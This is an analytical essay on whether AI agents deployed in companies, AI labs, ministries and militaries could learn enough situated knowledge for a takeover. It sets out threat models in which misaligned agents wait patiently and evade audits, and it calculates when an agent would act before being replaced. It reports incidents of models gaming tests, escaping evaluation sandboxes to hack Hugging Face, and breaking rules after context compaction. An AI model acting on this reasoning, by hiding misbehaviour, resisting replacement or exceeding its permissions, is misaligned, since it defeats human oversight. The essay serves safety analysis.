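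Zheng and colleagues tested Dream-RSI on nine tasks in four fields. On one algorithm task, it used up to 162 times fewer agent calls than a rival system. The tests on code for graphics chips are better evidence about the value of experience, because they compared Dream-RSI with the same agent using a fixed strategy. On two of these tasks, Dream-RSI produced similarly fast code with 2.43 and 1.79 times fewer attempts. On two others, its code ran 2.09 and 1.44 times as fast as the fixed-strategy agent's.

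Replay works well for code because a program does much the same thing each time you run it. A purchasing agent could replay last year's orders and discover that it should have tried the second supplier sooner. It couldn't find out how the castings supplier would have answered a tougher offer, because nobody made one. Replay leaves out whatever the agent hasn't yet encountered, which is the same limit Kelly saw in simulation.

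### Testing whether agents improve with experience

A rising score doesn't prove that an agent is learning on the job. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) warns that many tests use familiar settings whose rules the model may already know from training, so an agent that improves may only be recalling them. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) isolates the effect of experience by using five streams of 100 tasks, each stream from a different field. After every task, the agent gets feedback and can add to or edit a library of skills. The researchers compare its results with those of agents that do each task independently, and the difference shows how much the earlier tasks helped.

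*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to ordinary professional work. More than 50 experts developed its 120 tasks, which cover 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels. The agent must pass each level to reach the next, and later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best system cleared 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks.

Those results look poor, but they are hard to interpret as a measure of learning. Imagine an agent that has a constant 75% chance of passing any level it reaches. It would finish

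0.75⁵ ≈ 24%

of the tasks. It would also clear about 46% of all levels, since it would never reach many of them. Both numbers are close to the real ones, so the best system may have been no better at its fifth assignment than at its first. Or it may have learned a lot while the assignments became harder at about the same rate. The totals fit either explanation.

Some of the learning that matters to the knowledge-gap objection is also easier than what these tests require. To know about the deputy, an agent needs one correct note and the habit of reading it. But handling an unfamiliar dispute in the finance department takes judgement, and there is still little evidence that agents reliably build up that judgement over a long job.

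### What remains tacit

An agent can store only the information that reaches it, and much workplace knowledge never does. *PRAXIS* (2026) examines coding agents that run into undocumented conventions. In one case, an agent confidently submitted well-structured code that failed every test because it broke a convention shared by parts of the software. The convention wasn't in the requirements or in the code those parts depended on. Searching the code didn't reveal such conventions, and the agent had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. A purchasing agent that has never heard of the deputy likewise has no reason to suspect a gap in what it knows.

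*PRAXIS* adds, however, that this kind of knowledge can emerge during development work. When the coding agent failed its tests and the purchasing agent got no reply from the director, each got a clue that an outsider reading the manuals wouldn't. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), by contrast, argues that autonomous agents have no access to knowledge that people acquire by belonging to a group or interpreting a situation on the spot. It proposes that organisations write up this knowledge as skills that agents can use directly.

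Most people who keep tacit knowledge to themselves aren't trying to hide it. *Hivemind* (2026) reports that they are often too busy to explain what they know, or have few chances for informal conversation at work, especially when colleagues are remote. An agent involved in the work could get around these obstacles fairly easily, because its logs record what people do without anyone having to explain it. But people may become more guarded once they understand this. Ekelhart and colleagues cite research in which workers began to withhold knowledge when they expected others to use it against them.

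*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) takes up the sociologist Harry Collins's distinction between *somatic* tacit knowledge, which comes from having a body, and *collective* tacit knowledge, which comes from living in a society. Bodily skill is the clearer obstacle for an AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig observe that people are still more reliable at folding laundry or buttoning a shirt, and often better at reading a face or a tone of voice. A machine operator may hear that a press is about to jam, while an agent reading the sensor logs notices nothing. An agent can hire somebody who has the skill it lacks, as Luna did, but it then depends on that person's cooperation, which it might lose if it turned against people.

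Personal trust is harder to pass on than files, because it exists partly in someone else's mind. When a human buyer retires, the replacement can inherit the files but still has to win over the castings supplier. An AI agent might have less trouble, because a new instance with the same name, email account and notes would look to the supplier like the buyer it has dealt with for years. The supplier might never learn of the change. This would work less well for trust that depends on meeting in person.

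Rare situations are a further difficulty for AI systems, and an open revolt against an employer would be among the rarest. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that systems trained on past data handle common cases well but can fail on unusual ones. They cite rare medical diagnoses as an area where people keep an advantage. They expect this advantage to shrink but to last longest in the rarest cases.

### Headquarters and the branches

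Knowledge that agents do capture can move. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of the two cafés showed why a company might want it at headquarters, but headquarters also has to be able to process it all. They therefore extend the model to a chain of N branches, with a headquarters that can process information from only K of them. If the branches are alike, central ownership does better whenever

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

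As before, λ measures the gain from joint direction, and α measures how much of a manager's contribution remains without headquarters. With 100 branches and an α of one half, the formula guarantees an advantage for central ownership only when λ is above about 15 if headquarters can keep up with 10 branches, but the threshold falls to about 1.5 if it can keep up with all 100. As with the two cafés, central ownership can also have the advantage at lower values. AI raises K, so central control can become worthwhile even if nothing else about the business changes.

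Companies began using software to make local managers' decisions long before language models existed. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system at its headquarters that issued each shop instructions on when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples, so shop managers no longer had to plan these things themselves. With modern AI, a headquarters could do the same for decisions that depend on emails and conversations as well as sales figures.

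Knowledge can also move the other way, out from headquarters. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the two economists, Goldfarb argues that headquarters already has a lot of tacit knowledge. A franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while its branches often follow a manual. AI could give the owner of one restaurant the forecasting and stock control that used to require a large company, and the owner might then do without the head office.

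What any one agent could know depends on which of these happens. If knowledge moves to the centre, an agent at head office could end up knowing what a hundred managers used to know between them. In Goldfarb's version, general business skill spreads widely, but knowledge of each owner's dealings with suppliers and staff can stay with that owner. Neither outcome would combine what agents learn at the castings supplier, the bank and the defence ministry in one memory.

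### One model in thousands of companies

Thousands of companies may use the same model at once, but this doesn't give the model access to all their information. The weights are the same everywhere only because the developer trained them before the agents started work. As Shivam points out, two companies can use the same model and have different stores of experience. A bank's agent may run on the same weights as the purchasing agent, but neither can read the other's notes.

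Somebody could pool this knowledge only by giving agents in one company access to another's memory, or by training a shared model on data from both. *AI 2027* assumes a shared memory bank, and Patel's sketch of learning on the job assumes shared training. Most companies would object strongly to sharing memory, since their competitors may use the same model.

Contracts limit the second. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all told business customers that by default they would not train their general models on those customers' data. This fits Patel's complaint that all the work these models do adds very little to their weights. But a customer can agree to share data, a developer can change its terms for future contracts, and employees don't always use the company's account. OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, so an employee who pasted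 a supplier's email into a personal account might have added it to a later model's training data.

Customers may get an AI system through another company rather than directly from its developer. The AI firm in the customer support study trained its assistant on one client's chats and had other clients. Whether such a firm keeps its clients' data separate depends on its contracts and engineering, and a client would find this hard to check. Ekelhart and colleagues explain that once a skill has passed from one model to a successor, only records of how engineers built both models can show where it came from.

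AI developers can also train on what happens in their own workplaces without an outside customer's permission. Ekelhart and colleagues mention a programme at Meta that records employees' screens and keystrokes to train agents. Knowledge of how an AI company runs could therefore reach the weights sooner than similar knowledge about the manufacturer. That would matter most in the fast version of Christiano's story, in which the trouble starts inside an AI laboratory.

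Even if a developer had every customer's data, training on it might not teach a model about the deputy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research showing that language models struggle to learn facts that are rare in their training data, and the deputy appears only in one company's files. Patterns that recur across thousands of companies are much easier to learn, such as that the person who signs a document often relies on somebody else to read it, or that people tend to fill in the form after they have solved the problem. Such patterns would help with the sort of plan Bostrom had in mind, which needs few local facts. A model trained this way could infer that a new company probably has a deputy like this one, but it would still have to find out who that is.

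## How far companies, laboratories and governments have handed work over

How much situated knowledge AI systems can gather depends on where people use them and how much people let them do. An agent can learn about the deputy in finance, for example, only if the company gives it work there.

An organisation can use an AI agent only for advice. A purchasing agent, for example, might recommend a supplier and leave a buyer to place the order. The organisation can also let the agent do the work under review, drafting the order for the buyer to approve. Or it can give the agent authority to decide, and the buyer hears about the order afterwards, if at all. An agent that advises mostly learns what people ask about and which suggestions they accept. One that carries out the work also learns where the official procedure fails. One with authority sees how people treat whoever is in charge, which is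 closer to the knowledge a takeover would require.

### AI laboratories

Among organisations that publish figures, AI companies have handed over the most work. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 filing to go public that Claude had written more than 90% of September's contributions to its code. In the third quarter, the average amount of code per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has exceeded its monthly wage bill (excluding stock) since April.

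Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work, so Claude is mostly carrying out tasks under human review. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic didn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also didn't disclose how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes.

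The definition matters quite a lot. Suppose that contributions are measured by volume and that Claude's share was exactly 90%. The remaining tenth would then be

45 × 0.10 = 4.5

times the entire 2024 output per engineer, so people would be writing far more code than before. If Claude's share was 99%, they would be writing less than half as much as the 2024 total. Neither number shows who decides what to build.

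Anthropic tried to measure that more directly in a September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company went through internal records of its research and development, including Slack messages, and used ratings from its own models to place the work on a scale that Epoch AI devised. At AL0, the lowest level, AI plays no part. At AL3 it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at AL5 it finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with no human involvement.

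By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August (that is, it worked at AL4), up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that AI collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, and that none of the work reached AL5. An estimate based on records can miss what people decide in unrecorded conversations, so it may overstate Claude's share of the judgement involved.

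A company can supervise AI agents without having people read everything they produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Software therefore does most of the reviewing. A monitor checks every action before an agent can take it, and in August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

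OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The November update reported that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It also shows that the handover is uneven even within one laboratory, since these agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them.

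Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data like these show influential forecasts, including *AI 2027*, greatly overestimate the length of real tasks that agents can handle, and that the gap between forecast and reality is growing. This is a good reason to doubt that agents will gain authority quickly, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will learn, because a short task can reveal a local fact. The purchasing agent, for example, learned about the deputy from a single unanswered payment request.

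The most concrete sign of situated knowledge moving to agents comes from OpenAI's internal support for researchers. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, one team stopped holding sessions, and researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main support channels. OpenAI's staff say agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's own research systems. A new researcher would once have learned those systems' quirks from colleagues. An agent might work out the answer afresh each time and keep nothing, but it has the knowledge while it works.

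Anthropic's agents also join Slack conversations and schedule meetings, and the company uses Claude to run experiments, evaluations and safety audits. An agent doing this work could learn who is overworked, which results the company's leaders care about and what kinds of behaviour the audits tend to miss. Knowing what the audits miss might be more useful to a misaligned agent than anything else it could learn at the company.

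People still make the largest decisions. At OpenAI, they set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a very small part of what its agents write. METR, an independent research organisation, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR concluded human researchers remain in control and much of the acceleration comes from researchers using AI as an assistant. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

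Companies may soon hand research judgement to AI too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score against the human researchers' choices rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap. Lee expected companies to protect this sort of private knowledge, and Anthropic does protect it from outsiders, but the agents that run its experiments presumably work with a good deal of it every day.

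### Companies

Most other companies seem to be far behind. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compares the work language models could do in theory with what people actually use them for, giving more weight to uses where AI does the task than to uses where it helps someone. Actual use covers only a fraction of what is feasible. Companies that connect Claude to their own software mostly use it to automate tasks, according to Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index, but use of the model is concentrated in coding. So the work that other companies hand over is often the same kind that laboratories hand over.

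People can delegate an important task to an AI system and keep authority over the result. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. But someone who asks Claude to draft a contract can still refuse to sign it. Claude would learn what the contract contains but might not learn whether the other side accepted it.

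In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often required reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. In the short run, situated knowledge stays with people, because those who know about the deputy still work there. But a company that hires fewer beginners also trains fewer successors, so Christiano's reversal of the knowledge gap could start this way, many years before anyone notices.

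Employees can also slow the process down. In *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, Cawley (2026) reports from the same interviews that managers who push AI on their staff can make them feel watched. Experts who feel watched have a reason not to explain the shortcuts that the agent is missing. Experts also sometimes resist automation imposed from above, which can leave it fragile or abandoned.

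Anthropic's business departments may show where other companies are heading. *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (Hale, 2026) reports that contracts per legal employee there have risen 3.1-fold and deals per salesperson 1.7-fold, while people still conduct the sales calls and job interviews. An agent that prepares the contracts could learn which terms the company gives up under pressure and who can approve an exception. It would know less about why a customer hesitated on the phone, unless it was given a transcript of the call. Many companies already record their calls, so the agent could learn this too without anyone giving it more authority.

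The public examples of agents with real authority over money and staff are still mostly small experiments like Luna's shop, and even there people had the final say on dismissing a worker. Luna could learn a good deal about running a shop, but an agent in a bank's finance department would probably have less authority and be able to learn much more.

### Civil government

Ministries have handed over less work than AI companies, and in the best-documented cases they use language models mainly to prepare material for officials' decisions. In 2025 the Scottish Government used Consult, an AI tool built by the UK government, to sort responses to a public consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, and officials checked the results. A system doing this regularly could learn which groups object to which policies and what arguments they use. It wouldn't learn why a minister ignored some of those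 arguments, because ministers tend to explain that privately to a few colleagues.

Governments have also let software make decisions with very little checking, but that software didn't learn from its work. In the late 2010s, Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's annual income to estimate what they had earned in each fortnight, then sent them demands to repay welfare benefits. Many of the debts didn't exist, because people with irregular work don't earn the same amount every fortnight. The program had power over hundreds of thousands of people, but it applied one fixed calculation that stayed the same however many cases it processed.

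Consult and Robodebt show that a system's authority can be a poor guide to how much it learns. A system that issues penalties might learn nothing, but one that summarised every submission and drafted every reply might learn a ministry's politics in detail without having any formal power. A system's official title is an even poorer guide. In September 2025 Albania named an AI system called Diella as a minister with responsibility for public tenders, but the decree made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for setting it up and running it.

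An AI assistant in a minister's private office matters more to the knowledge-gap objection than an automated benefits system does, because it would see whom the minister replies to first and which officials can delay a policy without openly opposing it. It would not hear what people say in corridors, and people would still have the legal responsibility for signing.

### Armed forces

Most military AI is still narrow. In the Carnegie Endowment study, Steckler finds that the systems the US military uses mainly help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. But the military has also begun to use general-purpose models, in one of the most sensitive areas.

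Maven, made by the company Palantir, helps officers select and process targets. It relied mostly on computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, until Palantir recently added general-purpose models. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures for the US government, said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude raised the number to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war in Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day.

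Commanders still have to approve the use of force, so Claude's role in Maven is formally closer to advising than to deciding. Speed can weaken that distinction. At 5,000 targets a day, a team working around the clock has to handle one about every 17 seconds. Even if 100 people each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have an average of about 14 minutes per target. In that time, a reviewer may well be checking whether a recommendation looks normal rather than going through the evidence from the start.

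An agent in this job could learn what evidence officers require, which recommendations they reject and how their standards change when they are in a hurry. Knowledge of how an army decides whom to attack is far more relevant to a takeover than knowledge of spare parts. But Steckler doesn't report that Claude retains any of this knowledge from one day to the next.

Much of the military's knowledge also never reaches a computer in usable form. The manager of Project Linchpin, an Army programme for supplying AI, said in 2024 that the service's data was spread "all over the place" and unlabelled. An official on the surface navy's AI task force said the Navy captures only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce. A ship's crew knows which pump fails in heavy seas, just as the helicopter crews knew when to leave the Shadow drone behind, but an agent at headquarters can't learn this if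 nobody records it.

People also do most of the fighting. Steckler cites research on Ukraine which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. But the drones still need pilots, so Steckler's objection about weapons would apply even to an agent that had learned how headquarters chooses targets.

According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has removed many of its own non-legislative barriers to AI over the past 18 months, but adoption will stay within a few early-adopter offices unless the department builds up its policy, staff and infrastructure. Many people use the Pentagon's internal AI platform, but an officer who uses a chatbot to tidy up a memo counts as a user. That gives the chatbot the memo's contents without changing how the office makes decisions.

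### An uneven order of learning

AI agents are gaining experience in software and AI research first, partly because programmers can run code to see whether it works and already do much of their work on a computer. AI companies also have the newest models before anyone else and don't need a customer's permission to use them. Governments are slower because ministries have to answer to the law and the public, and armies have to test and manufacture new equipment and train people to use it.

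The gap in how much work these organizations have handed over may grow. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, agents could be taking over large parts of research while most of the Army's knowledge is still in the heads of its sergeants and mechanics. An AI company's operations may therefore be the first that AI systems learn thoroughly, long before those of a ministry or an army.

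This order supports the view that deployment supplies only part of the knowledge a takeover would need. Lee's objection is still strong for an army, where people hold most of the decisive knowledge and agents have access to little of it. It is much weaker for Anthropic or OpenAI, where agents already work more hours than people, help to test the models and can navigate the research systems.

Knowledge of an AI laboratory is unusually important because the systems that later work everywhere else are built there. A misaligned agent that understood how its developer tests new models might help a misaligned successor pass those tests, much as Agent-4 shaped Agent-5 in *AI 2027*. A ministry could then deploy the successor in good faith. The successor would know a great deal about how AI companies look for misalignment but almost nothing about the ministry, which it would have to learn about on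 the job.

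## Whether a long period of work would give people warning

A ministry that deploys a new AI system in good faith will probably start it on minor jobs and give it more to do if it does those well. According to the knowledge-gap objection, a misaligned AI's early plans would fail visibly, and years of ordinary work seem to offer plenty of chances for that. But those years also give a misaligned system time to learn, and it may do nothing wrong until it has learned enough.

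### Proving reliable in small jobs first

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that people would see an AI system's faults early, because it would have to perform reliably where less was at stake long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this kind of early correction because organisations generally adopt technology in steps, and each step requires good behaviour at the one before.

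The manufacturer might let its purchasing agent order stationery before letting it order castings. If the agent takes an instruction to cut costs too literally, it will buy pens that don't write, and the company will discover the fault after losing only the money it spent on pens.

This argument is strong for faults that a system can't hide, but weaker if organisations skip the steps. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, points out that AI already plays a part in consequential decisions, including in the US armed forces. It adds that companies in a race may deploy systems they know to be error-prone to move faster.

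Kapoor and Narayanan also discuss a system that behaves well during testing and early deployment but turns harmful once it has enough power. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They argue that developers can test for deception before and after release, examine the inside of a model, and use other AI systems to help. Even if all of that fails, they argue, the system would still have to get past ordinary safeguards, such as financial controls, to cause a catastrophe. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes their view, including the idea that people can make AI safe enough by controlling it without also aligning it.

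The stepwise argument is especially weak when a system is waiting for a better opportunity to cheat. Such a system has almost nothing to gain from cheating on a stationery order, so its honesty there is poor evidence of what it would do if it controlled the whole purchasing budget or a government ministry.

### What correction teaches

People who catch an AI system misbehaving will normally correct it, and may then feel safer than they should. In his 2023 talk, Christiano described this problem as a fork in the road.

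Christiano thinks that if a misaligned system began committing gradually worse offences, from flattery to falsified logs, it would probably stop early, before everybody was alarmed. An offence that people discover and give a low score is a mistake even from the system's own point of view. At some point the system understands that people respond to bad behaviour by checking more carefully, so limited misbehaviour doesn't benefit it. It then either gives up misbehaving or avoids only the kinds that people are likely to detect, and in both cases the visible offences stop.

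Correcting a large failure carries a similar risk. Suppose AI systems briefly took over a small country, and developers then trained every other system not to do that. Christiano worries that some of those systems would learn that an attempt has to be bigger to succeed. He would be surprised by anything as dramatic as a captured country, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that wrecks the server it is running on. He says small failures like that are excellent evidence if developers study them and don't simply train them away.

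Cotra reaches much the same conclusion about Magma, her imaginary AI company. Suppose its researchers catch their model, Alex, getting round the company's security. They penalise it, search Alex's past actions for similar offences, and invent situations that might tempt Alex to do it again. Cotra expects these measures to dramatically reduce the bad behaviour they can detect. But they would also make it more rewarding for Alex to avoid anything that people could punish later, which is likely to make Alex "more patient and calculating". After a quick and successful coup, nobody would be in a position to punish Alex.

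Neither argument is an experimental result, and both assume a system that understands it is being observed and wants something it could get by avoiding detection. A system that lacks either the understanding or the aim may just learn to stop wrecking servers.

An AI system could learn the same lesson from a long job, without any training. If the purchasing agent records every order that the auditors query, after ten years its notes will be a fairly good guide to what auditors look at. An honest agent would keep the same notes to make fewer mistakes.

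### Two explanations for a clean record

A misaligned purchasing agent may order the same castings as an aligned one to keep the company's trust while it waits for a better time to act. If both would behave identically every month, another good month gives the company no evidence about which one it has.

Good months do help to rule out misaligned agents that can't wait. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new agent has an 80% chance of being aligned, a 10% chance of being misaligned and impatient, and a 10% chance of being misaligned and patient. The impatient kind has a 20% chance each month of doing something that gives it away, while the other two never do. The chance that an impatient agent gets through two years unnoticed is

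0.8²⁴ ≈ 0.5%

so after two clean years the company can practically forget about that possibility. The chance that its agent is misaligned has fallen from 20% to about 11%. But nearly all of that 11% is now the patient kind, whose own chance has risen slightly, from 10% to 11.1%. Another twenty clean years would leave it where it is.

Safety tests have the same problem, according to Cotra. Suppose developers train a fault out of a model, find that similar faults disappear too, and eventually stop finding any. They would see this whether the training had worked or the model had learned to anticipate the tests. She expects that optimists and pessimists could cite the same results for years. She also sees no obvious experiment to settle the question, because people can't safely make civilisation vulnerable to a takeover to find out whether a model would attempt one. Apollo Research's report describes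 standard evaluations failing to pick out deliberately misaligned models, which suggests that this ambiguity is already a practical problem.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful about research. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further study could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before better measurements resolved the question. *AI is not normal technology* replies that the danger from AI is more like that of nuclear war, because it depends on billions of future choices about deployment rather than on one existing fact. Both comparisons seem partly right. Whether a particular model is waiting is a fact about that model, like the path of an asteroid, but a model, unlike an asteroid, could be trying to look harmless.

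Christiano expects experiments to reveal the danger in advance if it is real, but he adds that people would need some imagination to see what the results imply for the world outside the laboratory.

### What waiting would cost a misaligned system

Waiting is also risky for the AI system. A purchasing agent that plans to defect in year ten could lose its job before then, or its aims could change.

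The company could replace the waiting agent with a newer model. Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, went through three models in its first two phases. A successor may inherit the notes about the deputy in finance, but it needn't share its predecessor's aims. The developer could also retrain the model for an unrelated reason and change its aims without suspecting them. Or people could discover its aims, perhaps through a new test or a report from another AI system. Finally, another AI system or a group of people could take power first, and the waiting agent would have to defeat them instead.

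Let h be the chance that at least one of these things happens within a year. Let p₀ be the agent's chance of success if it acts now, and p₁ its chance if it acts in a year, after learning more. If the agent cares only about a successful takeover, waiting for the year is worthwhile when

(1 − h) × p₁ > p₀

Suppose another year in purchasing would raise the AI's chance of success from 10% to 15%. If h is 10%, waiting gives it a 13.5% chance overall, so it waits. If h is 40%, waiting gives it only 9%, so it does better to act now, while it knows less and will probably fail. This comparison covers only one year. An agent that expected to learn something decisive in the third year might wait even if the first two years lowered its overall chance.

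Fast replacement of models and slow learning therefore both preserve some of the protection claimed in the knowledge-gap objection. An agent that can learn a new workplace in a week hardly needs to wait, but one that needs five years to understand a ministry may be replaced first. If the risk of replacement is 40% each year, an agent has about a 13% chance of lasting four years, compared with 66% if the risk is 10%. A long probation could therefore be useful even if the agent behaves perfectly throughout, because the agent may be replaced before it ends.

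An agent also has the option of never rebelling. In the earlier example, where it valued staying in line at 1, a successful takeover at 3 and a failed attempt at 0, it needed a chance of success above one third. Now suppose it learns that the company will replace it next month, so that staying in line is worth only 0.2. The threshold falls to

0.2 / 3 ≈ 7%

and the agent might make an attempt that has a nine in ten chance of failing. If misaligned agents reason like this, people should expect to see visible failures mainly just before upgrades, retraining and shutdowns.

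An agent loses less by being replaced if its successor shares its aims. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 doesn't need to outlast its replacement, because it designs the replacement. Even without a plot, a developer that trains the next model in the same way may reproduce the same fault. The old agent would have lost its chance to take over, but the danger to people would be about as great as before.

Some AI systems couldn't wait for a better opportunity because they would care only about the current task. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes many models whose main aim is to do well in training and evaluation in this way. They wouldn't mind being caught later, and some might confess if that earned a better score. Since each instance would want only its own reward, one might report another. Redwood Research expects people to notice such systems before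 they become very dangerous.

It makes an exception for models that want people to keep deploying them. Such a model has a good reason to hide its misbehaviour, and perhaps that of other instances, since discovery could lead the developer to withdraw or retrain all of them. Such a model comes closest to the agent that waits for ten years, though it might be content to keep the job and never want to take over.

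Redwood Research also suggests that developers could give easily satisfied systems most of what they want for as long as they appear to cooperate. That would give the systems more reason not to rebel, so fewer would. People would probably also have fewer early failures to learn from, which seems an acceptable tradeoff if the systems really are that easy to satisfy.

### What people have noticed so far

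Most documented misbehaviour is the impatient kind. Redwood Research says that current models routinely write the expected answers into their code so that it passes tests, train on test data, and play down problems in their own work. People notice this, as Kapoor and Narayanan would predict, but noticing hasn't led developers to stop. Redwood Research warns that the evidence may never be incriminating enough to make them much more cautious. Christiano similarly said in 2023 that if a language model threatened to murder a user's family over a bad rating, he would love people to give up on language models, but he didn't expect them to.

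OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models undergoing the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* explains that the models were pursuing a test benchmark. That is a short-term aim, and people were bound to discover what the models did in pursuit of it. The incident is therefore good evidence that capable systems sometimes act immediately and reveal themselves.

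The incident is also evidence that exposure can come too late to prevent harm. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the activities leading up to the breach to May, about two months before its peak in mid-July. The incident doesn't show whether any other model is waiting to act, because such a model would have completed its evaluation normally and attracted no attention. How developers correct the models involved also matters, since this is the sort of failure that leads to Christiano's fork.

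### Changes after approval

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent has fixed aims and habits, which it either shows or hides. But an agent that remembers its work can also change without hiding anything. In October 2026 an opinion piece in Mint warned that such an agent could pass every quarterly review while its experience gradually moved it away from what the company had approved. For example, somebody mentions a budget once, and three months later the agent is choosing the cheapest supplier by default. The studies the article draws on support it fairly well, though some tested conditions chosen to make the problem as bad as possible.

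*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that an agent that retrieves an old task resembling its current one tends to repeat what it did then, which the paper calls *experience following*. This spreads mistakes, because a bad result goes into memory and the agent copies it in later tasks. The remedy was to limit strictly what the agent could store. Under these limits, a driving agent did worse at first than the same agent with an error-free memory, but overtook it after roughly 2,000 runs. When the agent stored everything, it fell further behind.

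The budget example comes closer to Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They gave agents professional tasks along with memories of the user's private life that had nothing to do with the task. In one case the user liked to skim novels, and the agent chose a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. Dabas and colleagues counted the share of important settings that changed for the worse, r, and compared memories that revealed such a trait with neutral ones:

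drift = r(trait) − r(neutral)

Across eight models, r was between 0.38 and 0.83 with the revealing memories and between 0.05 and 0.12 with the neutral ones. These are worst cases, because the researchers had repeatedly refined the 105 scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. When they shuffled the memories between scenarios, so that the wording no longer matched the task, 85% of the effect remained in one model and 41% in another. They also scanned 6,062 real software tools and flagged 608 as having settings that could drift. In a follow-up test, they caused drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools but in only 3 of 50 unflagged ones.

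Agents can also lose the rules they started with. When the text in front of a model gets too long, software usually replaces the older part with a summary, a process called *compaction*. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gives the example of an assistant with a rule against emailing anyone outside the company. It refuses to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Then the software summarises the conversation and leaves out the rule, and when somebody asks again, the assistant sends the contract.

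Chen tested seven models in 1,323 episodes. None broke a rule that was still in its context. After the software had summarised the context once, the models broke the rules 30% of the time on average, and the worst models did so 59% of the time. In a check on five of the models, the violation rate was 0% if the summary still contained the rule and 38% if it didn't. Chen used very short summaries, which made the rules more likely to be lost. The models didn't break rules in the protected instructions, which the software never summarises.

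The rules that disappeared were mostly company-specific. Summaries raised violations of such rules, like a spending limit or a ban on outside email, by 50 percentage points. They raised violations of general safety norms by only 6 points, because training had already taught the models to refuse requests that violated them. A company's rules are also situated knowledge, so the agent may forget the spending limit while its notes still record which deputy to approach for a payment.

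*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which an agent had to tidy an inbox and was told not to act without permission. The agent deleted nothing before the summary but made unauthorised deletions in 30% of sessions after it. Repeating the rule reduced this to 13%, so the missing rule explains much of the problem but not all.

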